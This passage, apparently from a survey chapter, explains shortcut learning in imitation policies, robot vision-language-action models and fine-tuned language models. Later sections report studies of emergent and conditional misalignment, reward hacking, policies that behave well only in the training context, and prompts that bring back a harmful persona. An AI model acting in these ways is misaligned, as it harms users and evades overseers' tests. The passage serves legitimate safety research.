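The game-playing agents learned by trial and error, so relying on a poor cue could reduce their reward during training. Many robots and self-driving cars learn from demonstrations instead. In imitation learning, a computer records each observation and action as an expert performs a task, and a network learns to choose the same actions. The simplest version, behavioural cloning, trains the network to predict the expert's action from the observation, as a classifier predicts a label.

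A network learning from demonstrations never acts during training. Once it is in use, its own actions determine what it observes next, and a small error can lead to situations the expert never encountered. Relying on a wrong cue can therefore cause the distribution shift that makes the cue fail.

### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network given images of both the road and the dashboard could learn to brake for pedestrians or to brake when the light is on. The light is an effect of braking, yet it predicts the driver's next action well, because a driver who is braking in one video frame is usually still braking in the next.

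Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames and includes five stops, each with 40 frames of braking. The brake light is still off in the frame where the driver decides to brake, and still on in the frame where the driver decides to release the pedal. A policy that brakes only when the light is on makes ten mistakes, so it is 99% accurate. On the road, the light is off at first, so the policy doesn't brake and the light stays off. The policy misses every stop because only five of the 1,000 frames could have taught it to start braking.

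De Haan and colleagues use the term "causal confusion" for when a policy fails because it treats something that accompanies the expert's actions as their cause. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual symptom as low prediction error on demonstrations but poor performance when the policy is used.

### When more information makes a policy worse

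Covering the dashboard would solve the problem, so this policy would drive better with less information. De Haan and colleagues looked for the same effect in two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. They trained pairs of networks on the same demonstrations, but one network in each pair also received the expert's previous action, either as an extra number or as a small symbol on the game screen.

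All the networks predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on held-out demonstrations. The scores of networks without the extra information approached the expert's as the number of demonstrations grew, while networks with it needed many more demonstrations or never caught up. In Pong, the extra information reduced the prediction error on held-out demonstrations but lowered the score in play.

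The researchers added this shortcut themselves. They cite a more natural example from Wang and colleagues (2019), who trained policies to drive in the video game GTA V. One policy also received the car's recent path as input.

| Policy | Prediction error (perplexity) | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the recent path | 0.834 | 144.9 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Doesn't see it | 0.989 | 269.0 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

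Overfitting probably doesn't explain the bad driving, since the policy given the path as input predicted held-out demonstrations better. But the table doesn't show which cue was responsible. The policy may have inferred its previous actions from the path and repeated them, or its own path may have soon become unlike any of the expert's.

### Testing causal graphs by intervention

The demonstrations can't easily show which observations caused the expert's actions, so de Haan and colleagues propose to find out by experiment. They represent each possible causal graph as a list G with a one for every variable that influences the expert and a zero for every other variable. A single network learns a policy for every graph:

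π_G(X) = f(X ⊙ G, G),

where X is the observation and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, so the zeros hide variables from the network. The researchers choose G at random during training. They then run the policies for different graphs, record the total reward from each run, and use linear regression to estimate how much each variable helps.

Suppose the car's policy scores 10 when its input includes only pedestrians, 2 when it includes pedestrians and the light, and 0 otherwise. Including pedestrians then adds 6 points on average and including the light subtracts 4, so the method keeps the pedestrians and hides the light. With 30 variables there are more than a billion graphs, but the regression needs only one weight per variable. The method works if the effects of the variables are roughly additive.

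The method identified the correct graph in both control tasks within tens of trial runs. It also improved play in all three Atari games, where another network first compressed each screen into 30 or 50 numbers. In Pong, the variables it kept described the ball and paddles, and the ones it hid described the added symbol.

However, the method needs a reward for each run, which pure imitation doesn't provide. The researchers also tried asking the expert what to do where the candidate policies disagreed, but this was ineffective on the Atari games. The method also needs the input variables to be separate. When the researchers mixed the three inputs of one control task, the score after 30 runs fell from −137 to −145. Pfrommer and colleagues later avoided the need for rewards and expert answers by changing each demonstration's starting situation, though they illustrated this on only two simple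 control systems.

### Copying the previous action

A policy can often infer its previous action from two consecutive frames, even without a cue such as a brake light. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, call a policy that repeats its previous action a copycat. Their example is a car waiting at a red light. The driver brakes in every frame until the light turns green and then accelerates in every frame, so copying the previous action is right in every frame except the one where the driver switches. But when a copycat controls the car and starts with the brake on, it keeps braking even after the light turns green.

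They expect copying when the expert's actions change slowly and past actions are easy to infer from the observations. To test this, they trained policies on six simulated robot tasks, giving them joint positions from two frames but no velocities. They then measured how well a separate network could predict each action from the previous nine. In all six tasks, the imitator's actions were easier to predict than the expert's. For a one-legged hopping robot, the prediction error was about an eighth of the expert's. One walking robot fell because it kept its right knee extended when it should have bent it, and some policies for a running robot never got it moving.

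Adding a second frame improved the reward in five of the six tasks. A single frame contains no information about velocity, and the walking robot's reward rose from 363 with one frame to 592 with two, compared with 2,428 for the expert. The two frames give the policy the velocity it needs but also the previous action, which it can copy, so removing the history isn't a good general solution.

Wen and colleagues instead trained the network to discard information about the previous action unless it also helped predict the next one. For the hopping robot, this increased the error on held-out expert actions about tenfold but raised the reward from 293 to 683. Prediction error on demonstrations can therefore be a very poor guide to which policy will perform better.

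Newer policies may copy past actions less often. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (2025) reports that diffusion policies, which produce actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers, used past actions too little in three simulated tasks.

### Robot datasets that don't overlap

Many current robot policies are vision-language-action models. They start from a network pretrained on images and text, then learn from demonstrations to turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) told three such policies to put a spoon on a towel, and all three consistently picked up a can of Coke instead. The policies were trained on Open X-Embodiment, which combines over a million recordings from many separate collections. The spoon task came from one collection and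 the Coke task from another, so the policies seem to have chosen the task based on how the scene looked.

As with the X-rays from two hospitals, combining the collections creates the shortcut. Suppose that two equally large collections share no camera viewpoints and no tasks. The viewpoint then identifies the collection, which gives exactly one bit of information about the task. Xing and colleagues divide this by the average entropy of viewpoint and task, which measures how varied they are, and get

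strength of the link = 4 / (C + 4),

where C is the sum of the entropies of viewpoint and task within both collections. With one viewpoint and one task per collection, C is 0 and the strength is 1. With four equally common viewpoints and four tasks in each, C is 8 and the strength is 1/3. The viewpoint still rules out half of the tasks, but it no longer picks out a single one. Only overlap between the collections can remove the remaining bit.

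Researchers trained π0, a widely used vision-language-action model, on a real robot arm with two cameras. The demonstrations showed one object from one viewpoint and another object from the other. When the researchers tested the policy with the viewpoints swapped, it succeeded in 20% of trials. After they added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints, it succeeded in 75%, and they no longer saw it rely on the viewpoint. The new demonstrations also gave the policy more practice, but that can't be the whole explanation, because generating images of the existing demonstrations from the other viewpoint raised success to 55%.

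More varied demonstrations can also make a policy generalize worse. In a simulation, the researchers increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint. A smaller policy's success on new combinations of task and viewpoint fell to zero, because every viewpoint now identified a task.

### Moving the camera and the objects

Most tests of these policies use LIBERO, in which a simulated robot arm handles household objects. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed seven aspects of its tasks and tested ten policies. The table gives success rates for some of the ten.

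| Policy | Original | Camera moved | Arm starts in a new pose | Objects added or moved | Instruction reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 77.1% | 81.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3% | 16.8% | 43.7% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 70.4% | 61.0% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 50.3% | 34.3% | 71.8% |

The camera test moves only the camera that films the scene, so a policy can partly compensate by using a camera on the robot's wrist. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) therefore hides the wrist view when measuring robustness to camera changes.

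These success rates don't show why a policy failed. With a fixed camera, a policy can learn to convert a position in the image directly into an arm movement, which will be wrong once the camera moves. When Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations, its success rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with a moved camera, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with new starting poses. Moving the camera doesn't change the required movements, but a new starting pose may require movements the policy has never learned, so lack of skill is a more plausible explanation for the failures with new poses.

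Newer policies do better overall. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that π0.5, the successor to π0, succeeded 84.6% of the time across all the changes. But the paper's own model, which ranked fourth of the fourteen compared, succeeded only 9.8% of the time when the camera moved.

### Changing the instruction

The results for reworded instructions look fairly good, but a policy that ignores instructions would also pass this test. When Fei and colleagues left the instruction blank, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on one group of tasks as it had with the instruction. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the policy tended to fetch the original object.

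Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, found that without instructions OpenVLA-OFT completed 69.1% of the standard tasks and π0.5 completed 51.7%. Both completed only about 10% of a group of tasks that all used the same scene. In the other groups the scene usually indicated the task, so the policies could usually fit the training data without using the instruction. *LangForce* (2026) reports a similar result on 24 tasks from another simulator, where a policy trained without instructions succeeded 44.6% of the time and one trained with them succeeded 47.8% of the time.

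Fang and colleagues gave the policy new instructions in familiar scenes and recorded whether it carried out the new task or the old one, to distinguish reliance on a wrong cue from a lack of skill.

| Policy | Touched the requested object | Completed the new task | Touched the old object | Completed the old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 83.6% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 9.6% | 63.0% | 45.0% |
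| π0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 65.6% | 60.9% |

A policy that is given a new task but skilfully completes the old one has followed the wrong cue, as in goal misgeneralisation. Removing the old object from one set of scenes raised average success on the new tasks from 20% to 40%, so some of the earlier failures were not due to a lack of skill. With the old object removed, π0 touched the requested object in 92.7% of trials but completed the task in only 51.1%. Many of the remaining failures came after it had found the right object, which points to a lack of skill.

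*From Intention to Execution* (2025) reports the same kind of failure across 50 simulated tasks. In unfamiliar situations, policies often appeared to attempt the right task but carried out the movements badly.

### Following the instruction to the wrong place

A policy can respond to the instruction without using the requested object's visible position. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six policies by recording where the gripper first closed. When they swapped the positions of the requested object and another object, five policies almost always went to the requested object's old position. The sixth, π0.5, usually did too, but it reached the moved object in 42 of 200 trials.

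The policies could have been following either the scene or the instruction, so another test kept the scene fixed and changed the requested object. OpenVLA-OFT and two others went to the place they had learned for that scene. π0, π0.5 and a variant of π0 mostly went to where the newly requested object had been in training, so they had learned to use the object's name as a cue for a location.

The instruction can affect π0.5's movements directly or through the image, where the object's name helps the network locate the object. The researchers blocked each route in turn and counted how often the policy reached a moved object, excluding cases where it might have done so by going to another familiar location.

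| Route blocked | Moved objects reached, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| None | 29 |
| Through the image | 0 |
| Direct | 64 |

π0.5 was therefore already using the object's visible position, but the direct route often overrode it. With the objects in their original places, blocking the direct route still left 199 successful reaches out of 200, so ordinary tests would not have revealed the conflict.

Strengthening the route through the image and suppressing the direct route raised task success with moved objects from 16.6% to 40.8% in one group of tasks, without further training. The gain may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the strength of this correction partly on starting positions that they also used in the final tests. Still, the policy must already have been able to complete many of the tasks it had been failing. This complicates the claim in *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) that scores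 above 90% largely reflect mappings memorised from the training data.

The correction made no difference for a bottle of barbecue sauce, which the network could not reliably locate in the image from its name. In another set of tasks, when the researchers moved objects more than 30 cm, the corrected policy reached half of the objects but completed only 13% of the tasks. A policy may use the right cue to choose where to go and still be unable to complete the task.

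## Which features fine-tuned language models follow

Language models can learn the wrong cue from text, just as robot policies can from images. Suppose someone fine-tunes a language model to separate computer code from prose, meaning they continue training a pretrained model on new examples. If all the training passages with code are in Spanish and all the prose is in English, the model can reach perfect accuracy on them by using either the language or the presence of code. Spanish prose and English passages with code then serve as a conflict test, because the two cues point to different labels.

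An August 2026 study ran this experiment and found that the model followed the language. The study then repeated it with 37 text features, each either present or absent. Some are mechanical, such as capital letters or leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits. Others concern style, such as emotional tone, or content, such as false claims, harmful advice and sycophancy (going along with a user's mistaken claim). These features gave 663 usable pairs. The study trained on each pair in both directions, for example on Spanish code against English prose and then on English code against Spanish prose, which made 1,326 contests.

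The main experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model with 1.7 billion weights. For each contest, one AI model wrote passages with the required combination of features, and another checked that both features were right. The two classes drew on the same pool of topics, so the topic couldn't reveal the label. The fine-tuned model then read each passage and answered with one of two arbitrary letters, X or Y.

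### Feature strength

The study measures the outcome of a contest in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two labels. For language against code, the result D is

D = ½ × (log-odds for "Spanish" on Spanish prose + log-odds for "English" on English code).

The model's actual labels are X and Y, but each corresponds to one language in training. D is positive if the model follows the language and negative if it follows the code. The author then gives every feature a single number s, its feature strength, and predicts that

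D(A, B) ≈ s(A) − s(B).

This works like the scores that Brown and Young fitted to the choices of their maze agents. Suppose language has a strength of 9 and code a strength of 4. The predicted result is the difference, 5, which means odds of about 148 to 1 for the label that the language suggests. If the trained model gives log-odds of 6.2 on Spanish prose and 3.4 on English code, the measured result is their average, 4.8, which is close to the prediction. If medical content has a strength of 1, the predicted results are 8 for language against medical content and 3 for code against medical content.

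When fitted to all the pairs but one, the scores correctly predicted the winner of the remaining pair 92.4% of the time. The features also formed a fairly consistent order. When one feature beat a second and the second beat a third, the first also beat the third 98.4% of the time. Differences in passage length predicted the winner little better than chance.

Leetspeak and the language a passage is written in were among the strongest features, and both affect nearly every word. Lying, harmfulness, sycophancy and the writer's references to being an AI were among the weakest. If a monitor is trained to detect dishonest answers and the dishonest examples also share a tone or format, it may learn to detect that instead.

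To test whether the lies were too subtle, the author made the losing feature in each contest more intense where possible, for example by making every sentence in a passage false. One such passage claimed, in a flat tone, that clockwork engines under the Atlantic cause the tides. A model trained on data where lying and emotional tone went together still gave it the label for unemotional text, at odds of about 270 to 1 (5.6 nats of log-odds). Greater intensity shifted the log-odds by 3.7 nats on average, enough to reverse 58% of the closest contests but not the decisive ones.

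All the safety-related features were stronger under fine-tuning in Qwen3.6-27B, which has about 16 times as many weights as the smaller model. Harmfulness improved most, while the others stayed near the bottom of the ranking. Lying may be weak partly because recognising a false claim requires knowledge that a small model lacks, whereas any language model can easily tell Spanish from English.

### Probes and fine-tuning

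Training a linear probe on the frozen language model, as in decoding, takes less compute than fine-tuning. The study's main probe used the model's activations (its internal numbers), averaged over all the tokens (words and word fragments) in a passage. Feature strengths predicted the probe's results even better than they predicted the results of fine-tuning, giving the correct winner in 96.5% of held-out pairs.

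A short calculation suggests why. Suppose that feature A adds a vector a to the average activations when it is present and −a when it is absent, and that feature B does the same with b. The two training classes are then centred on a + b and −a − b, so a simple probe measures position along the direction a + b. In a conflict test with A present and B absent, its score is

(a − b) · (a + b) = ‖a‖² − ‖b‖².

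The probe's score is the squared length of a minus the squared length of b, so the probe follows the feature with the longer vector. If a has length 3 and b has length 2, the score is 9 − 4 = 5 in favour of A. This formula is exact for a classifier that picks the nearest class average and approximate for the probes in the study. The effect of vector length resembles the effect of amplification on availability, since a feature that changes the activations more is easier for the probe to use.

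The measured activations fit this account well for probes but much less well for fine-tuning. For instance, a random string inserted once in a passage barely changes the average activations, but a model can learn to detect it through fine-tuning. The fine-tuning results more closely matched the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers. The rank correlation between a feature's effect on the activations and its strength under fine-tuning was 0.85 at the last token and 0.63 for the average over the passage.

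The ranking for probes was almost the same in four other language models, with rank correlations of 0.98 to 0.99. The rankings for fine-tuning were less similar, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.92. Testing a probe is therefore not enough to predict which feature a fine-tuned classifier will follow, but testing another language model may help.

### Naming the intended feature

Unlike an ordinary image classifier, a language model can read a description of its task. Some prompts defined one of the two features and included an instruction to ignore every other property of the passage. Compared with a neutral prompt, these moved the fine-tuned model towards the named feature in the large majority of cases. They usually helped when the model had been favouring the other feature, which is when a designer would need them. Naming one of the strongest features sometimes had the opposite effect, perhaps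 because the model's reliance on it could not increase much further.

In the larger model, with 27 billion parameters, naming the feature in the prompt worked quite well even for lying. The model must therefore have been able to extract some information about whether the passage was false, although it made little use of that information when the prompt was neutral.

Naming the feature in the instruction hardly changed the probe's results, even when the instruction came before the passage and could influence how the model processed it. The activations for the passage also stayed nearly the same. The instruction seems to change which information the model uses to answer more than how it represents the passage.

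Adding counterexamples also helped, and their number mattered more than their share of the data, as in the calculation with memorised exceptions. With a whole group of counterexamples added, such as English code with the label for code, the model correctly classified the remaining unseen group in 69% of pairs. Adding a group usually failed when the shortcut was more than about 12.7 nats stronger than the intended feature. Most of those failures involved lying and other safety-related behaviour.

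### Reversing the correlation

For some pairs of features, which one the fine-tuned model learned depended on which values went together in training, so not every feature has a fixed strength. The model learned mood when confident passages were happy and hedged ones were sad, but it learned confidence when the pairing was reversed. The pairing also changed which feature the model learned for sycophancy and hedging, sycophancy and remarks in brackets, and argumentative structure and an inserted string.

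These reversals occurred almost only with fine-tuning. One reason is that, for probes, training along a − b and testing on a + b again produces ‖a‖² − ‖b‖². With fine-tuning, reversals were more common when the two features had similar effects on the activations, but some similar pairs didn't reverse. The author found no conclusive explanation.

Results were also unreliable when two features were nearly equal in strength. In about 40% of these fine-tuning runs, the model gave the same label to almost every input and used neither feature. Retraining on the same data sometimes changed which feature the model followed. The ranking is therefore most useful for pairs with a large difference in strength.

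A person designed the study's experiments, but AI systems ran most of them, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The author thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, and puts the chance that the overall story is right at about 80%. The main worry is the process that generated the passages. An unintended pattern in the passages could affect every language model in the same way, so agreement between models doesn't rule one out.

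### Earlier pretrained models

Earlier language models also relied only weakly on abstract features. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) studied models that decide whether one sentence follows from another. In the MultiNLI training data, if all the words of the second sentence appear in the first, the second usually follows. But "The doctors visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctors", although both contain the same words.

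The researchers generated 30,000 test pairs, half of which contradicted this shortcut or one of two narrower versions of it. BERT, then a leading language model, and three older designs did well on ordinary MultiNLI tests. But when the shortcut gave the wrong answer, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT scored 0% on pairs that swapped the subject and object.

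The training data contained 2,158 pairs that supported the word-overlap shortcut and 261 that contradicted it. In 133 of those 261, only the first sentence contained a negation. A model could fit these 133 pairs by learning a second shortcut, that such a negation signals a contradiction, without relying any more on sentence structure.

BERT probably had the grammatical information, since McCoy and colleagues cite a separate finding that it did well on tests of subject–verb agreement. Adding pairs like those in the test to its training data also made the failures less severe.

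Later work found that pretraining could shift this preference. Warstadt and colleagues found that their RoBERTa models needed far more text to prefer grammatical features than to represent them. They scored the preference from −1, for a model that always follows the surface feature when the two conflict, to +1, for one that always follows grammar, with 0 meaning no systematic preference. They combined four grammatical features with five surface features, and tested the models on sentences built from new templates so that recognising a familiar pattern wouldn't be enough. The gains of harmfulness and lying in the 27-billion-weight model are in the same direction, but that comparison changes the model's size and version as well as its pretraining, so it doesn't show which change was responsible.

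### Behaviour tied to the training context

A language model that writes whole responses can also use features of the prompt to decide how to behave. If a feature marks the context in which training took place, the model may behave well there and differently elsewhere. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built a model in which this happens. Their starting point is a mixture of policies:

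π(y | x) = w₁π₁(y | x) + w₂π₂(y | x) + …,

where x is the prompt, y is the response, and the weights w add up to 1. Each policy may behave differently on different kinds of prompt. If reinforcement learning changes only the weights, it selects among existing policies and leaves the policies themselves alone.

The researchers write each weight as a softmax, so that wᵢ is proportional to e^(ηᵢ) for an adjustable number ηᵢ. Gradient ascent on the expected reward then changes that number at the rate

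wᵢ(rᵢ − r̄),

where rᵢ is the policy's average reward on the training tasks and r̄ is the average for the whole mixture. Suppose that two policies start with equal weights and earn 0.6 and 0. The mixture's average is 0.3, so the first number rises at a rate of 0.15 and the second falls at the same rate. The researchers prove that policies with less than the highest reward eventually disappear from the mixture. A policy's behaviour on other kinds of prompt has no influence on this.

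To create such a mixture, they fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small open model, on example responses to multiple-choice questions, each tagged A or B. Half the responses began with the name Alice, and these answered correctly under tag A and refused under tag B. The other half began with Bob and did the reverse. After training, the model used each name about half the time.

They then trained the model by rewarding correct answers only on questions with tag A. It came to use the name Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on the same questions rose from 40% to 63% under tag A and fell from 40% to zero under tag B. When they trained on tag B instead, the model lost its accuracy under tag A.

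The effect doesn't depend on an artificial tag, since it also appeared when the two contexts were different reading and science tests, and when one policy reasoned in English and the other in Chinese. Another version marked tasks with years. Training on tasks marked 2025 improved the model on those tasks, but it still did poorly on tasks marked 2026 and 2027. Further training on 2026 tasks didn't help with 2027. If a model had learned to behave this way, regular retraining on recent tasks would always leave the next year's tasks uncorrected.

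Barzdukas and colleagues show that rewards on one set of tasks can select a policy that fails on another. However, they put the conditional policies into the model themselves, and they don't claim that natural failures will closely resemble their examples. The experiment doesn't show how often models form such policies without deliberate help.

### Conditional misalignment

Models can learn a link of this kind from a mixture of good and bad examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, also gives harmful or extreme answers to unrelated questions. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues tested whether common remedies remove this behaviour or only confine it to certain contexts.

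In one experiment, GPT-4o was fine-tuned on recipes. One fifth were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were ordinary recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard test questions. When the questions were moved to a related setting, it gave harmful answers 8.7% of the time to a remark about being bored on a fishing trip and 4.3% of the time to a question about making quick money in the maritime industry. The model had come to treat the sea in general, rather than only fish recipes, as a cue for harmful answers, including answers unrelated to food.

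They also mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. As a cue, they used a system prompt, which comes before the user's message, to instruct the model to put its answer in a Python template. The table gives the share of misaligned answers to the same questions.

| Insecure code in training | GPT-4o with coding prompt | GPT-4.1 with coding prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
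| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Without the coding prompt, the rates stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1 at every mixture up to 90% insecure code, so a standard safety test would have missed most of the problem.

The training loss helps explain why mixing has this effect. If each response is either harmful or harmless, and 20% are harmful, a model that ignores the context can do no better than assign a 20% probability to harm everywhere, which gives an average loss of 0.50. A model that recognises the coding context can reduce the loss almost to zero. Using the context therefore reduces the loss much more when harmless conversations are added than when the model is trained on insecure code alone. This explains the conditional behaviour but not why the harm extends beyond code.

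Training on harmless conversations afterwards worked better. After 10,000 of them, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 0.41% of questions with the coding prompt, still about ten times the rate without that prompt. The effect also varies by model. When the training prompts asked for insecure code for teaching purposes, test prompts with a similar educational framing led GPT-4.1 to give misaligned answers in 7.1% of cases, but GPT-4o in only 0.3%.

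Some evidence comes from more realistic training. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), cited by Dubiński and colleagues, studied models that had learned reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in their tasks' tests, during reinforcement learning. Safety training on chat-like prompts removed the resulting misalignment from chat-like evaluations, but up to 70% of it remained on some evaluations where the model acted as an agent.

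### Inoculation prompting

A developer can try to choose which cue a model ties to unwanted behaviour. Inoculation prompting does this by adding an instruction to the training data that asks for the behaviour, then leaving it out when the model is in use. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. The model normally learned both habits. When the training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English but still often used capitals. An instruction about capitals had the reverse effect.

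The researchers suggest that the prompt works by making the behaviour less surprising. Suppose a model would initially answer in Spanish 1% of the time. If it chooses between only two languages, each Spanish example produces a gradient of 0.99 on that choice. If the instruction already raises the probability to 95%, the gradient is only 0.05, so training does little to change how the model behaves without the instruction. This resembles gradient starvation, with the instruction as the feature that has already made the loss small.

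Several results support this explanation. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets, while irrelevant instructions didn't. After Tan and colleagues taught a model that someone called Bob speaks Spanish, "You are Bob" worked as an inoculation against Spanish. A similar association between Alice and capital letters had a weaker effect.

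The method can also reduce a model's reliance on an ordinary shortcut. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*, trained Llama 3 8B to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In training, reviews that mentioned ambiance always scored 3 or 4, and all others scored 2 or less. The test reversed this relation. Training with an instruction to give higher scores to reviews about ambiance recovered most of the accuracy lost to the shortcut. Instructions that named a different concept, such as food, did much worse.

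The feature-strength study named the feature the model should use, while this experiment named the shortcut. Both changed which feature the model relied on, but inoculation requires the developer to know what the shortcut is and to remove the instruction later.

The wording of a training instruction can strongly affect what a model learns. Wichers and colleagues trained a model on conversations in which the user's answer to a maths problem was always right, which taught it to agree with users even when they were wrong. Telling the model during training to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct reduced this, but the instruction was much less effective when "behave" was changed to "respond". Instructions that brought out more of the unwanted behaviour before training generally worked better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in the four cases where the researchers could measure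 this.

*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that inoculation prompts often failed to bring out bad advice or broader misalignment, possibly because the model refused them. The researchers tried ten rewordings of one prompt and kept the most effective, which asked the model to play a villainous adviser.

### Prompts that bring the behaviour back

An inoculated model can still show the unwanted behaviour in some contexts. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code while instructing it to be malicious and evil. Without a system prompt, the model seemed largely safe. But harmless instructions, such as to be truth-seeking or honest, brought back misaligned answers, and the rate reached 31% with one prompt. The same instructions had no such effect on the original model or on one trained with secure code.

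Another experiment mixed 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format, with 3,000 ordinary examples. Models trained on this data called themselves Hitler in 31% of replies when a question used the format. The researchers then trained ten models with the added instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". This suppressed the persona in nine of them when they were tested without a system prompt, but those nine claimed to be Hitler almost every time when the training instruction was present.

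Even the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought the persona back at a substantial rate. These models seem to have relied partly on the instruction's wording or general form, more than on its meaning. But the rate varied widely between training runs, from 0% to 90% for one similar prompt. A different inoculation prompt worked better, and only instructions very close to it restored the persona.

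Training a model on its own responses reduced the problem in some cases. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, using an instruction that asked for wrong answers. When they later repeated the instruction with other questions, 11.6% of answers were misaligned if GPT-4.1 had trained on its own responses, compared with 21.6% if it had trained on another model's. After GPT-4.1 trained on its own responses, instructions with a similar form but a harmless or opposite meaning no longer had any observed effect. DeepSeek-V3.1 also benefited from training on its own responses, but Qwen3-32B didn't.

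Including written reasoning in the training data also reduced misalignment. For DeepSeek-V3.1, misalignment under the original instruction was 18.4% in the experiment without reasoning and 3.1% when the responses included it. Training on responses from the same reasoning process, but with the reasoning removed, gave 6.3%, so most of the improvement didn't require training on the reasoning text.

These differences may explain why inoculation has looked more successful in practice. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that it reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, where models learn from their own responses and write out their reasoning. But they tested the models without the inoculation prompt, so the reduction doesn't rule out the conditional behaviour that Dubiński and colleagues found when they tested models with prompts similar to the inoculation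 prompt.

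## What feature choice does to accuracy under shift

Relying on a shortcut doesn't lower a model's accuracy until the inputs change, and the size of the drop then depends on how they change. If the shortcut is the background of a bird photo, the link between bird and background can change, so that waterbirds appear in forests. The shortcut can also disappear, for instance if someone photographs the birds against a plain wall, or it can take a value that never occurred in training, such as snow.

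### Three kinds of shift

Most networks use a mixture of features, so suppose that a model's margin on a bird photograph is

margin = evidence from the bird + evidence from the background.

The evidence from the bird is normally distributed across images, with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 1, and it alone classifies 93.3% of images correctly. The background adds 1 to the margin when it matches the bird and subtracts 1 when it doesn't. This weighting is very close to the best possible if 95% of the training backgrounds match and the two kinds of bird are equally common.

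| Test images | Background only | Mixture | Bird only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of backgrounds match | 95% | 97.9% | 93.3% |
| 50% match | 50% | 84.3% | 93.3% |
| 5% match | 5% | 70.7% | 93.3% |
| No background | 50% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Snow, which the model treats as water | 50% | 84.3% | 93.3% |
| Snow, which it treats as water three times as strong | 50% | 53.3% | 93.3% |

Reversing the link between bird and background lowers the mixture's accuracy by 27 points, compared with 90 for the model that uses only the background. Experiments show a similar gradual decline. *SpurAudio* (2026) tests classifiers that learn to recognise sounds from one or five labelled recordings. Their accuracy fell when the background noise no longer matched recordings of the same class, and fell further when it more often matched those of a different class. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI);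 From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that, on coloured digits, standard methods stayed accurate when colour had its usual relation to the label but did badly when that relation was reversed.

Removing the background lowers the mixture's accuracy by less than five points, but only because the example assumes that a plain wall counts as no evidence. In the skin-lesion example from D'Amour and colleagues, however, the absence of doctors' ink was evidence that a lesion was harmless. In use, the network would be given images without ink, because it is meant to help with the judgment that the ink records. If it relies on ink, it will lean towards classifying every lesion as harmless.

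When a feature the network relies on takes an unfamiliar value, accuracy depends on how the network extends what it has learned. If a bird classifier that relies on the background treats snow as an extreme form of water, it labels nearly every bird a waterbird, and its accuracy is close to chance even though the birds are as visible as before.

### Equal test scores and different random seeds

Networks can rely on different mixtures of features even when they share an architecture, a dataset and a training procedure. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated images, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A larger network, pretrained on a much bigger image collection and then fine-tuned 30 separate times,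 had the same standard deviation of 0.1 points on ordinary images but 1.9 points on images with reduced contrast. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on altered ones.

The copies also made different mistakes. The researchers tested them on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. Two copies of ResNet-50 gave different answers on 51% of these images, compared with 25% of ImageNet images from the same classes. Some of that increase is unavoidable because networks that are wrong more often have more chances to disagree.

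The medical results are less dramatic. Ten copies of a network that detects eye disease differed more on images from a type of camera not used in training than on the standard test. Copies of a network that identifies skin conditions varied in accuracy within several skin types, but chance could explain most of that variation, and the differences seemed systematic for only one skin type.

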